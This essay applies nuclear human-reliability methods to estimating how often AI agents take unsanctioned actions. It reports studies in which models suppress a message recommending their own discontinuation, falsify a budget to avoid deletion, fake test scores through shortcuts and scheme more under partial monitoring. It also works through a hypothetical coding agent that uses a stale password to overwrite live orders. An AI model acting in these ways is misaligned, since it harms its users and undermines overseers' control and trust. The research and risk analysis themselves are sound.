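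Hollnagel's objection to the word "error" is strongest when analysts call an action wrong only because it turned out badly. The Fort Calhoun crew followed their procedure and believed their gauge, so calling their action an error explains little. But analysts can estimate risk without the label. They need to know how often crews stop the pumps when the reactor needs water, and they can count that without deciding whether anyone was at fault. They can count how often AI agents delete the only copy of a file without permission in the same way.

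His complaint about looking at only one part of the system applies to agents too. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the same model's rate varied so much between agent products that a base rate for the model alone would be of little use.

### Multipliers for agents

Nuclear analysts multiplied factors partly because they could not test crews under every combination of conditions. A developer can test an agent under all of them. Eight conditions, each present or absent, make 256 combinations, so 1,000 runs of each would take 256,000 runs. That is fewer than half the samples Järviniemi and colleagues collected when they measured such effects. The results would show whether the effects of the conditions multiply, add or combine in some other way.

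The conditions would have to change, since some, such as working at night, don't apply to an agent. Some effects may also be too large for a multiplier to be useful. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, removing the consent passage raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. The multiplier is 171 if the true rate with the passage is 0.1%, and 1,710 if it is 0.01%. A small test that finds no cases is compatible with both rates, so a developer who applied the multiplier to another task could be wrong by a factor of ten. Measuring the rate without the passage on the new task would be safer.

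## How well nuclear estimates matched simulator crews and each other

Researchers have only occasionally compared HRA estimates with what people did. The results depend on what the comparison measures, because a method may rank tasks correctly by difficulty but get the probabilities wrong, and two analysts may agree on a number that is far from the true probability.

### Estimates compared with known error rates

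*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews the early tests. In the most favourable one, from the 1990s, Kirwan gave 30 analysts the same 30 tasks. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, another method common in the British nuclear industry. Kirwan had an error rate observed in plants or simulators for all but one of the tasks.

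On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the known rate, and no analyst had fewer than 60% within that range. About 77% of the analysts gave estimates that correlated significantly with the known rates. The analysts were poor judges of their own accuracy and were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

A factor of ten is a generous margin. If the true rates all lay between 0.001 and 0.1, someone who answered 0.01 every time would always be within it. The correlations are therefore better evidence of skill than the 72%. Kirwan also left out tasks in which staff must reason through an unfamiliar problem, and the remaining tasks were more like maintenance than diagnosing an accident.

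In a 1992 experiment by Zimolong, two methods gave roughly the right average failure rate but were poor at predicting which conditions were harder. Forty-eight people ran a simulated factory under 12 combinations of motivation, workload and information load, and failed to stop a machine in time for maintenance in 2.9% of cases. THERP estimated 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on the multiplier, and SLIM, in which judges weigh the conditions, estimated 3.7%. But the judges' ranking of the 12 combinations by difficulty correlated only weakly (0.38) with the actual ranking, and THERP could not distinguish between the combinations. The judges were not experts, so specialists might have done better.

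### Fourteen crews at the Halden simulator

The first major comparison of human-reliability estimates with the performance of reactor crews in simulated accidents took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarizes the results. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each faced four accidents. Thirteen teams of analysts estimated how likely the crews were to fail at specified actions, using methods that included THERP, ATHEANA, MERMOS, CREAM, HEART, SPAR-H and CESA-Q. The Halden staff assessed the crews without seeing these estimates.

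Two of the accidents began with a burst steam-generator tube and two with a loss of feedwater. Each type had a basic version and a harder one, in which instruments failed or other faults hid what was happening. Three of the actions show how much this mattered. (Simulator problems reduced the usable feedwater runs to ten.)

| What the crew had to do in time | Failures with clear indications | Failures with missing or misleading indications |
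|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the steam generator with the burst tube | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Start feed-and-bleed cooling before the steam generators boiled dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Shut the backup valve behind a leaking relief valve | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Many of these failures were delays. Every crew eventually isolated the right steam generator, for example.

The relief valve gives the cleanest comparison. In all 14 runs, the valve stayed slightly open after the crew tried to close it. When the indicator showed "open", all seven crews shut the backup valve within the five minutes allowed, but when it showed "closed", none did. Clearer signs of the leak appeared only after the deadline.

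These results support ATHEANA's premise that a misleading situation can make competent crews fail. But the failure rates are conditional on faults the researchers chose, so they don't show how often a real plant would have an accident and a false indicator at the same time.

Crews in the same scenario moved through the procedures at different speeds and in different orders, which changed the information they had later. Most methods assume a typical crew that follows the procedures as expected.

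### Rankings and probabilities

Taken together, the methods' predicted failure probabilities for the burst-tube accidents correctly fell from the hardest action to the fourth hardest, but differed little among the five easier actions. Individual methods often got the order wrong, and some gave actions of very different difficulty failure probabilities less than ten times apart.

Predictions for the same action in these accidents differed by up to a factor of 100, even after the NRC excluded the highest and lowest. For the loss of feedwater, they differed by a factor of ten or slightly more.

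Many of the methods underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the hardest actions. One team used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, and estimated a 2.5% chance of failure for the leaking valve with the false indicator, but all seven crews failed. The team had assumed that crews would diagnose the situation correctly once they were following the emergency procedures.

Fourteen crews were too few to test the estimates for easy actions. Zero failures in 14 attempts is compatible with a true failure probability anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.13. Showing that an HEP is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The NRC therefore gave more weight to a difficulty ranking that also reflected near misses and the problems crews had during the actions.

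No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low. This is a problem for analysts who screen actions with a simple method such as SPAR-H, assuming that its estimates err on the side of caution. They may dismiss an action as unimportant because the method underestimated it.

Analysts who worked out how a crew might fail, as ATHEANA and MERMOS require, often correctly described what crews later did, but their probabilities were not necessarily more accurate than other analysts'. The Halden results therefore support using these methods to find dangerous situations more than they support using them to estimate probabilities.

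The study also tested THERP's treatment of dependence. Seven crews failed to start feed-and-bleed cooling before the steam generators boiled dry, but all seven started it in the next 25 minutes, before the core would have been damaged, one with about a minute to spare. Most of the analysts had used THERP's dependence formulas and overestimated the chance that a crew that missed the first deadline would also miss the second.

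Under high dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, so the chance of all seven succeeding would have been below 1%. Under moderate dependence, that chance would have been about one in three, so seven crews are too few to rule out moderate dependence. The result gives some support to Dougherty's argument that a crew gets more chances to correct a mistake as new evidence arrives.

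### Different analysts using the same method

All but one of the methods at Halden had only one team, so the study could not show whether other analysts would have reached the same numbers. An earlier exercise suggested they might not. In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy had 15 teams analyse tasks at a German reactor. At first, the teams divided the tasks so differently that nobody could compare their results.

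The organisers then specified one precise error, failing to notice that part of a valve had not closed. The estimates still differed considerably. Analysts using THERP sometimes chose different tables and often chose different rows of the same table. Boring and colleagues point out that the exercise had no observed error rates, so it couldn't show which team's estimate was most accurate.

A later American study addressed both problems. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account, and *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) summarises it. Four crews from an American plant worked through accidents on their own training simulator. Nine teams of analysts made predictions. Two teams used ATHEANA, two used SPAR-H, two used ASEP, two used a method from the American power industry, and one used a hybrid.

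The researchers obtained data on four actions. All four crews failed the hardest, three of four failed the next, and none failed the other two. Most of the predictions ranked the actions correctly, though some confused the two hardest. As at Halden, many teams underestimated the difficulty of the hardest action.

Two teams using the same method usually produced estimates within about a factor of ten of each other, though SPAR-H's results were less consistent than those of the other three methods. The agreement was better than the researchers might have expected from Halden, but the analysts had some advantages. They could visit the plant and interview its trainers, and some had taken part in the earlier study. The sample was also small, with only two teams per method.

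Liao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to choices the methods leave open. Analysts had to decide how finely to divide a task, how long each part would take and whether to allow for recovery. Some also applied a method to conditions it didn't list.

Every team rated the same action as the easiest, but their estimates of how likely crews were to fail at it varied widely. The analysts apparently had no shared view of how often a crew fails when conditions are good. This is a serious problem for methods that start from a base rate, because an error in that rate carries through to the final estimate.

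### Errors of commission in the tests

In both the Halden study and the American study, analysts predicted only failures to take a required action. One such action at Halden was stopping safety injection once the burst tube was under control. All 14 crews did this, and the researchers rated it the easiest action in the burst-tube accidents. Neither study had analysts predict the opposite mistake, cutting back injection too early, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

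The Halden recordings captured something close to an error of commission. While cooling the reactor after the tube burst, four of the 14 crews released steam at full rate when the pressure difference between the reactor and the steam generators was large. This triggered an automatic system that closed off the steam lines, and three of the four crews didn't immediately realise what they had caused. The procedure required crews to release steam at the maximum rate.

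The event under study was a failure to cool the reactor quickly enough, so only one crew counted as failing. Scoring side effects separately from the task, as *SNARE* does for AI agents, would have recorded all four.

Kirwan's 30 tasks appear to have included some errors of commission, since the analysts had trouble modelling them consistently with HEART and JHEDI. But the 72% covers all the tasks together, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates for errors of commission were.

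No method was consistently the best at Halden, which encouraged the NRC and the American power industry to combine features of several methods in IDHEAS. Neither simulator study tested IDHEAS, so its better basis in data does not yet show that its predictions are more accurate.

### Counting opportunities as well as errors

Special experiments with licensed crews will always be small. Data programmes instead use the simulator sessions that operators attend for training. To produce HEPs, they have to count opportunities for error as well as errors.

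In the NRC's SACADA database, instructors divide a training scenario into small objectives, such as responding to an alarm, and record how the crew did on each. Every objective that a crew attempts counts as an opportunity for error, whether or not anything goes wrong. In HuREX, a South Korean programme, analysts use records of simulator sessions to count how often operators had to perform each type of task and how often they made an error.

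These counts work best for required actions. Wrongly stopping a pump isn't part of any training objective or procedure step, so there is no natural way to count the opportunities for it.

In *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, Levine (2025) used SACADA and the NRC's broader IDHEAS-DATA collection to build models that calculate error probabilities for gathering information, making decisions and carrying out actions. Levine checked the results against operating experience from German plants and against the American simulator study. The simulator comparison is a weak test of the probabilities because it has only four crews. Levine also says that errors of commission still need to be better identified and treated.

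Analysts now have more data, but they still need judgement. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce high-quality data and reliance on experts among the field's main limitations.

### Crews simulated with language models

Language models could in principle supply the thousands of accident runs that human crews can't. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated control room with three language-model agents in senior, middle and junior roles. The agents share one conversation while the software feeds them the events of an accident.

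The researchers compared the simulated crews with the real accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, not with human crews in a simulator. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the correct decision, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident. Pass rates on the wider realism checks were 43.5% for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl.

The match in timing is weaker evidence than it seems. A fourth agent, the moderator, watches for behaviour that departs from history, including "historically implausible recovery", and gives the crew members hidden instructions to correct it. The simulation of Three Mile Island also lasts only about 150 minutes. A crew that the moderator steers away from early recovery will therefore tend to reach the right decision late. The language model's training data probably also included accounts of both accidents.

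Even without the moderator, the comparison could not validate an error rate. The real crews failed in both accidents, so a simulated crew that always failed would match them. A better test would use the Halden scenarios, where some crews succeeded and others didn't, and check whether the simulated crews fail about as often as the real ones. It would also need to check whether they respond to a false indicator as real crews do.

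### What margin to allow

A reasonable rule of thumb is that an estimate for a routine, required task could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but more than a quarter of the estimates in Kirwan's test were off by more than that. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution centred on the true value, having 72% of estimates within a factor of ten implies an error factor of about 33. THERP's tables give most entries an error factor of 3, which looks far too narrow for a finished estimate.

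For diagnosis with missing or misleading instruments, the true probability may be much higher than the estimate. The ASEP team's estimate of 2.5% was too low by a factor of more than 20, even allowing for the small number of crews. For errors of commission, these tests don't support any particular margin.

Regulators can still use such numbers because many decisions depend on comparisons. The NRC notes that relative values are often enough to draw conclusions about safety. If a method overestimates the danger of two actions by a factor of five, the ratio between its estimates is still correct. Comparisons work best for similar actions, such as reading the same pressure before and after the plant replaces a poor gauge. They work less well for very different actions, because the Halden methods overestimated some and underestimated others.

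Comparisons between people and equipment are riskier, because an error in the estimated HEP has no matching error in the equipment's failure rate. In the parachute example, the jumper's failure to pull the cord accounted for ten-elevenths of the reserve's failures. If the true HEP were a tenth of the estimate, that share would fall to half, and a better-made reserve would be as useful as better training. Regulators can test whether such an error would change a decision by raising and lowering the HEP tenfold.

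## Measuring what raises or lowers an agent's rate of unsanctioned actions

The Halden studies had too few crews to separate the effects of stress, training and procedures. Researchers can run experiments that separate such effects in AI agents. In one, Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

### Twelve conditions, varied independently

The researchers built 11 environments, each with an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour. In one, an assistant selects the workplace messages that a chief executive needs to see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. Suppressing that message counts as unsanctioned. In another, the model filters spam and might discard a genuine security alert.

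For every run, software randomly picked a setting for each of 12 factors and added the matching text or files. To create a goal conflict, for example, it inserted several long messages about a change in company strategy that clashed with the goal in the model's instructions. A second model then judged whether the unsanctioned behaviour had occurred, using a description the researchers had written for that environment.

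Random assignment avoids a problem with plant records, in which bad conditions tend to occur together. A crew that is short of time is usually also under stress, so an analyst can't easily tell which of the two caused an error. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) examine this difficulty for SPAR-H in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*. In the agent experiment, a threat to the model was no more common in runs with a goal conflict than in runs without one.

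Järviniemi and colleagues call the first six factors in the table "strategic" because an agent pursuing its own goals would have reason to respond to these factors.

| Factor | What changed | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the model has a stated goal | Among the largest, usually upwards |
| Goal conflict | Whether people in the scenario want something different | Among the largest, usually upwards |
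| Threat | Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Less consistent |
| Oversight | Whether a person will apparently check its actions | Weak and inconsistent |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything | Weak and inconsistent |
| Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning | Less consistent |
| Instruction against misalignment | Whether the prompt forbids acts people would disapprove of | Among the largest, usually as instructed |
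| Independence instruction | Whether to act alone or consult people | Among the largest, usually as instructed |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | Smaller than the other instructions |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | Up for Anthropic's models, down for Meta's |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | No consistent direction |
| Tag name | The label the model puts on its reasoning | Very small |

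*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of the study, reports that a goal instruction or a goal conflict changes the rate of unsanctioned actions by a factor of roughly 1.5. The figure varies with how capable the models are.

### The same arithmetic as SPAR-H

The factor of 1.5 is an odds ratio. Järviniemi and colleagues estimated it with a logistic regression, in which the probability of unsanctioned behaviour is

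P = 1/(1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁ − *c*₂ − … − *c*₁₂)).

The number *b* sets the starting rate for one model in one environment, and each *c* is the effect of one factor's current setting. The formula is easier to read as odds:

P/(1 − P) = exp(*b*) × exp(*c*₁) × exp(*c*₂) × … × exp(*c*₁₂).

Each factor therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. The researchers prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%.

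SPAR-H's correction formula, HEP = *pk*/(*p*(*k* − 1) + 1), does the same with a base rate *p* and a combined multiplier *k*. Dividing it by 1 − HEP, which is (1 − *p*)/(*p*(*k* − 1) + 1), gives

HEP/(1 − HEP) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The base odds *p*/(1 − *p*) correspond to exp(*b*), and *k* to the product of the other terms. SPAR-H's multipliers are in effect regression coefficients that its developers chose by judgement. A multiplier of 50 for a missing procedure is equivalent to a coefficient of about 3.9, and an odds ratio of 1.5 to a coefficient of about 0.4.

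The later *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) applies the formula only to results that would otherwise exceed one. This still leaves a jump, because the formula reduces a result just above one to about a half, while a result just below one stays as it is.

Suppose three conditions each multiply the odds by 1.5, so that *k* = 1.5³ = 3.375.

| Base rate | Multiplying the rate by 3.375 | Multiplying the odds by 3.375 |
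|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the base odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.429. Multiplying by 3.375 gives 1.446, and 1.446/2.446 = 0.59. The three conditions slightly less than double the rate here, although the same conditions more than triple the rate of a rare behaviour. An odds ratio of 1.5 therefore doesn't mean "one and a half times as often" when the behaviour is already common.

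### How solid the factor of 1.5 is

Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of the 253 combinations of model and environment. When a goal instruction or goal conflict had a large effect, it raised the rate of unsanctioned actions in 92% of cases. This is good evidence that the direction of the effect is general and not specific to one scenario. The 92% excludes combinations in which the factor made no clear difference.

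The size of the effect is less certain, particularly for the more capable models. Much of it comes from one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending the email counts as an unsanctioned action. Recent Claude models almost never withheld the email without a goal conflict, but often did with one. Many of them were asking the user to confirm first, which is not a harmful action taken through a tool and is arguably what a careful assistant should do when colleagues disagree.

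The researchers repeated the analysis without this environment and three others where the behaviour might have an innocent explanation. In one of those, many models had simply failed to read all the files. With the four environments removed, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models but barely changed for the less capable half. A developer working with a recent model therefore shouldn't assume that 1.5 applies.

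The weak results for oversight and efficacy suggest that these models mostly don't weigh consequences carefully. An agent that did would misbehave less when someone was going to check, or when misbehaving would achieve nothing. But the goal conflicts and threats often ran to several paragraphs, while the cues about efficacy were more subtle, so some models may have missed them.

Telling an agent that someone will check its actions changes how often it attempts unsanctioned ones, but a reviewer who actually checks can stop an attempt. THERP's allowance for a second operator is for actual checking, so these results are not an argument against having a reviewer.

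UK AISI treats the cause of these effects as unresolved. A goal conflict might lead a model to pursue its own aims against those of its users, or it might only draw the model's attention to an opportunity. The difference matters mainly when an estimated rate is applied to a new situation, because a model that responds to conspicuous opportunities would misbehave in different situations from one that has an aim to protect.

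### Why the base rate is still unknown

A regression of this kind produces a starting rate as well as multipliers, but it doesn't supply everything an analyst needs, because the rates come from environments that the researchers had altered to produce the behaviour. Some environments needed only a couple of changes, while others needed around a dozen attempts or substantial rewriting.

Even with agents, measuring what affects a very rare behaviour takes a large number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 900 runs per condition if the base rate is 10%, and about 78,000 if it is 0.1%.

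Altering the environments can also produce misleading results. Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a model faces replacement, see no misbehaviour, and rewrite it 20 times until they do. Accidents of wording probably account for some of the misbehaviour in the version they keep. If they then remove the threat, they may also disturb that wording, and the rate will tend to fall whether or not the threat influenced the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis.

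The researchers tested each change on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the 12 factors, not just the combination most likely to cause trouble. This should keep the comparison between conditions roughly fair, but the random draws favoured settings that the researchers expected to cause misbehaviour. For example, three-quarters of runs had a goal conflict, so the tuning relied mostly on those runs and could have exaggerated the effect of a conflict. The researchers don't consider this a major limitation.

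No precaution of this kind can recover the base rate. Across the whole study, 21% of samples contained unsanctioned behaviour, but that figure reflects the tuning, the choice of settings and the decision to collect more samples from some combinations than others, so it means little. GPT-5, for example, did nothing unsanctioned in ten of the environments but failed to flag a wrong automated decision in 30% of runs in the eleventh. The odds in the eleventh were at least a hundred times higher than in the largest of the other ten, which had 793 GPT-5 runs, and that difference is far greater than a factor of 1.5.

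Knowing the multipliers isn't enough to tell a developer how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how often the agent oversteps in ordinary runs. The same three factors of 1.5 raise a rate of one in a million runs to 3.4 in a million, and a rate of one in a thousand to 3.4 in a thousand.

An odds ratio measured at a base rate of 20% may also not hold at one in a million. Nuclear analysts are wary of very small estimates. Whaley and colleagues suggest 10⁻⁵ as the lowest value for a single HEP, because below that level causes outside the analysis start to dominate. Their example is an operator having a heart attack, which happens to men in their forties about once in a million hours. A developer who multiplied a low base rate by several favourable factors could likewise get an estimate smaller than the chance of a fault that the tests never covered.

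One alternative is to estimate a lasting trait of the model and use it to predict behaviour on new tasks. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) did this for traits such as risk aversion in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They multiplied two logistic curves, so that predicted performance peaks in a middle band of the trait and falls on either side. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. An agent's willingness to act without asking might also have such a band, since too little would leave work undone and too much would lead the agent to overstep. But the tasks were simple multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had used prompts to push the models towards one extreme or the other. Nobody yet knows whether the approach works for harmful actions.

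### Do the conditions combine independently?

Like SPAR-H, the regression assumes that each condition multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other conditions. In one exploratory check, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether efficacy mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was watching, or when it had certain instructions about how to reason. They found no significant interactions and did not look further, partly because they expected such interactions to be small.

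Another check gives more reason for doubt. For a few pairs of model and environment, the researchers ran the same settings 30 times each, which showed how well a perfect formula could predict behaviour from those settings. On average, a regression on the 12 factors and the details specific to each environment captured about half of what such a formula could, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less. The fuller regression already included almost everything the researchers varied, so interactions are an obvious candidate for the missing half. Some of it also comes from randomly chosen material that the regression didn't include.

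Results from other experiments are hard to reconcile with independence. In one scenario, an agent running Gemini 3 Pro has to summarise a budget in which deleting the agent is the cheapest option. It falsified the figures in 3% of runs with a plain prompt and in 59% after researchers added a passage from a commercial browser agent's instructions. Removing only its file-editing tool cut the rate to 7%, but when all its tools were removed, the rate was 63%.

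If the tools had independent effects, these numbers would mean that removing the other tools multiplies the odds of falsification by about 23, so an agent with only the editing tool would falsify the figures in about 97% of runs. That is possible, but it seems more likely that one tool's effect depends on which others are present. The direction of the effect also varied between models, with Gemini 3 Pro scheming more when it had tools and Grok 4 scheming less.

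The effects of incentives in the same scenario seemed more predictable. Removing the threat of deletion cut the rate from 59% to 3%, and making the agent's analysis less decisive cut it to 7%. If these effects were independent, making both changes would reduce the rate to about 0.2%. With all incentives low, the observed rate was 1% (one run in 100), which is consistent with that prediction. Unexpectedly, telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later sometimes raised the rate, apparently because this mention of oversight reminded the agent that it could edit the spreadsheet first.

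*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations on a larger scale, with 400 scenarios and five models. It counted a run as scheming if the agent covertly pursued a goal at odds with its task.

- **Neither goal nor pressure.** The rate was between 22% and 32%, depending on the model.
- **Pressure only.** The rate rose by 2 to 8 percentage points.
- **A long-term goal only.** The rate rose to between 74% and 81% for the four models with published figures.
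- **Both.** Pressure added little to the effect of the goal.

The last result may not be an interaction, because factors that act independently on the odds would also produce a small extra increase when the rate is already high. For example, if pressure raises a rate from 27% to 32%, it multiplies the odds by 1.27. The same odds ratio would raise a rate of 79% to about 83%, an increase of less than four points.

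The goal multiplied the odds by between 6 and 16, far more than the Institute's 1.5. The most likely reason is that the goals were different in kind. Järviniemi and colleagues gave models aims such as achieving business results, which don't require misconduct. In one of Ruan and colleagues' scenarios, the agent is a security auditor at a bank whose goal is to gain lasting access to the systems and make itself hard to remove. An agent that acts on this goal is close to following instructions, which means that much of the increase comes from actions that don't meet the definition of unrequested.

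The absolute rates in *SchemeArena* are unreliable for two further reasons. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had misbehaved in it. They also used a model to judge the runs, and reported that it had 83% accuracy and 83% precision and missed no scheming. Those figures are compatible only if the judge flagged every run in the validation sample, so the sample can't show whether the judge would recognise a run without scheming.

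Partial oversight raised the rate here too. When the agents were told in their instructions that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning, scheming rose by about five points in each of the three closed models. With 400 scenarios, a rise of that size in one model could easily be chance, but a rise in all three is stronger evidence, and it agrees with the budget experiment. An analyst might naturally give "supervised" a multiplier that lowers the estimated rate, when partial supervision may raise it.

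The findings on pressure conflict more clearly. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) offered models a safe tool and a harmful one for the same job, warned them against the harmful one, and applied six kinds of pressure, including shortage of time and money. All six made models choose the harmful tool more often. In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, Mouzouni (2026) varied one sentence of the instructions over about 10,000 trials in which a coding agent could fake a perfect test score with a planted shortcut. Deadlines, bonuses and threats of dismissal had no detectable effect on how often it did so.

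Sample size is part of the explanation. Mouzouni ran each sentence about 50 times per model, and zero cases in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. If the base rate is 1%, a deadline could multiply the odds by 1.5, or even by 5, and probably go unnoticed, so the experiment rules out only large effects.

The situations also differed. The coding agents could finish their task honestly, so a deadline gave them little reason to cheat. In *PropensityBench*, the safe tool always returned an error, so only the harmful one could complete the task. Pressure may matter mainly when the legitimate route is blocked. If so, a single multiplier for time pressure would be too high for most tasks and too low for the dangerous ones, where that route is blocked.

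Mouzouni did find one large effect. Describing the job as a puzzle with hidden clues raised Claude Sonnet 4's use of the shortcut from at most 2% to about 40%, although the instructions still told it to respect all rules. The size of the effect varied with the shortcut. The rate rose from 12% under the plain description to 68% when the shortcut was easier to reach, but only from 0% to 2% when it was harder to use. The effect also depended on the model, since GPT-4.1 never took a shortcut in 1,850 trials. Describing the job differently seems to change what the agent thinks the task is, which is a bigger change than adding a little pressure to the same task.

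Multiplying odds is therefore a reasonable default for combining several conditions that each have a modest effect, but a poor one for changes to an agent's tools or its understanding of the task. Developers should test those changes in the exact combination that users will have, which usually takes less work than establishing how each part interacts with the rest.

### Which nuclear factors carry over

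Several of the conditions that nuclear analysts rate have a counterpart in an agent's instructions or tools, though the evidence for some is mixed.

| Nuclear factor | Counterpart for an agent | Effect in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting objectives | A stated goal that clashes with what people want | Odds multiplied by about 1.5 on average |
| Quality of procedures | Instructions on what the agent may do | Large and usually in the intended direction |
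| Interface | Names and descriptions of tools | Odds multiplied by about 8 for one model |
| Time pressure | A deadline in the prompt, or a limit on steps | Clear in one study, undetectable in another |
| Supervision | A statement that someone will check | Weak, and sometimes the reverse of what was intended |
| Experience and training | The model itself | Part of the base rate |
| Fatigue and time of day | None | – |

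Conflicting objectives carry over to agents most directly. In HEART, they can multiply an error rate by up to 2.5. SPAR-H has no separate factor for them, though Whaley and colleagues count conflict between groups, such as engineering and operations, as a problem of work processes. The agent figure of 1.5 is similar in size to HEART's only by coincidence, since HEART's value concerns people's errors.

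Procedure quality also has a good counterpart for agents. Whaley and colleagues call a procedure "incomplete" if it lacks necessary information, and "poor" if it is ambiguous or wrong. The tasks from which Qu and colleagues removed the consent passage were incomplete. But one kind of agent instruction has no real equivalent in a control room. Telling operators not to do anything their employer would dislike would hardly help, because crews who stop the pumps already believe they are doing the right thing. For agents, an instruction of this kind was among the most effective changes that Järviniemi and colleagues tested.

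When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool an innocuous name, o4-mini's rate of choosing it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tool's function and the warning about its consequences stayed the same. SPAR-H's multiplier for a misleading interface is 50, but that covers instruments that give wrong information. The model still had the correct information, so this case is closer to a badly labelled switch.

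Time pressure should be split into available time and stress. Whaley and colleagues rate available time by comparing it with the time the task needs, and treat the feeling of being rushed as stress. Telling an agent that a job is urgent resembles only the stress, because it doesn't make the agent work faster or leave it less time to think. For an agent, the equivalent of too little time is a cap on the number of steps it may take or the amount of text it may produce. None of these experiments varied such a cap.

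Training is a different kind of factor for agents than for human operators, because it can't vary between two runs of the same model. In SPAR-H, an operator with less than six months' experience gets an adverse rating on this factor, and the rest of the calculation doesn't change. But a retrained model may respond differently to every other factor, so the developer has to remeasure the base rate and the multipliers.

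SPAR-H's "fitness for duty" factor covers fatigue, illness and time of day, none of which applies to an agent. The closest equivalent to fatigue is an overload of context, as Bellay and colleagues suggested. People's performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues tested something comparable by raising the number of false alarms in a security review from two to six, and the number of emails to filter from 8 to 16. Across the environments, extra material of this kind made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and had almost no effect on Google's, so no single multiplier could describe all three.

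## Finding the situations in which agents do unrequested harm

Experiments on goals, threats and tool names measure how agents behave in situations researchers have already thought of. Agents at work also meet situations nobody planned, such as an expired password or a file that has moved. Nuclear analysts had the same problem with operators, and in 1997 Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues complained that there were no practical guidelines for identifying operators' unrequired actions in advance. ATHEANA's search for accidents that mislead operators was one answer, and it needs few changes to work for agents.

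### A search for a coding agent

A fictional company lets a coding agent work on its web shop. A developer types, "The March sales report shows the wrong total. Find out why and fix it." The agent can edit the code, run commands and log in to a test database of made-up orders. In the base case, it queries the test database, finds and corrects a mistake in the code, runs the tests and reports back.

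The analysts then choose a harmful act. For a reactor, they can start from the functions that protect the core. A company has no equivalent set, but it can list what would be harmful to lose or expose, such as customer records, backups, passwords and security settings. In this example, the act is overwriting orders in the live database.

Next they write down the agent's habits, including the good ones. The NRC points out that the mental shortcuts behind operators' errors are often the same ones that make them fast and skilled, such as matching a new event to a familiar pattern. A coding agent might habitually try another route when one fails, use any password it finds in the project, and reset the test data before running tests.

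ATHEANA analysts use prompt words such as "larger", "smaller", "faster" and "slower" to find deviations from the base case. For an agent, "missing", "denied", "impossible" and "misleading" are more useful. With each word, the analysts ask what would make overwriting live orders seem right to the agent.

| Prompt | What the agent finds | Why changing live orders might look right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The test database has no orders for March | The live database has them, so the agent works there |
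| Denied | The test database rejects the agent's password | Another password, in an old settings file, works |
| Impossible | The code is correct, but someone entered an order twice | Deleting the duplicate corrects the total |
| Misleading | The live database has the name "staging", a common label for test copies | The agent believes the orders are made up |

A rejected password is mostly harmless if the agent has no other way to log in. It becomes dangerous if an old settings file contains a working password for a live database misleadingly named "staging", and the project's instructions say to reset the database before every test. Following what appear to be its instructions, the agent logs in, runs the reset script and replaces the shop's real orders with made-up ones.

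This scenario combines two types from the NRC's list of scenarios that mislead crews. The rejected password is an impasse, and the database's name creates a "garden path", in which strong early evidence points to the wrong explanation and people then discount evidence against it.

The analysts now need the probability of the context. Suppose the test database rejects the password in 2% of jobs, 5% of projects contain a password for a live database, and 40% of those databases have a misleading name. The context then occurs in 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0004 of jobs, or 4 in 10,000.

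To estimate the conditional rate, they build a copy of the project with a fake database in place of the live one and run the agent on it 1,000 times. If the agent overwrites the orders in 150 runs, the conditional rate is 15%. They can also rename the database "production" and repeat the test to measure how much the name matters, which a panel of experts could only debate.

The rate per job is 0.0004 × 0.15 = 0.00006. A company with 100,000 such jobs a year should expect six overwritten databases. If restoring from a backup fails one time in ten, an average of 0.6 databases a year will be lost permanently.

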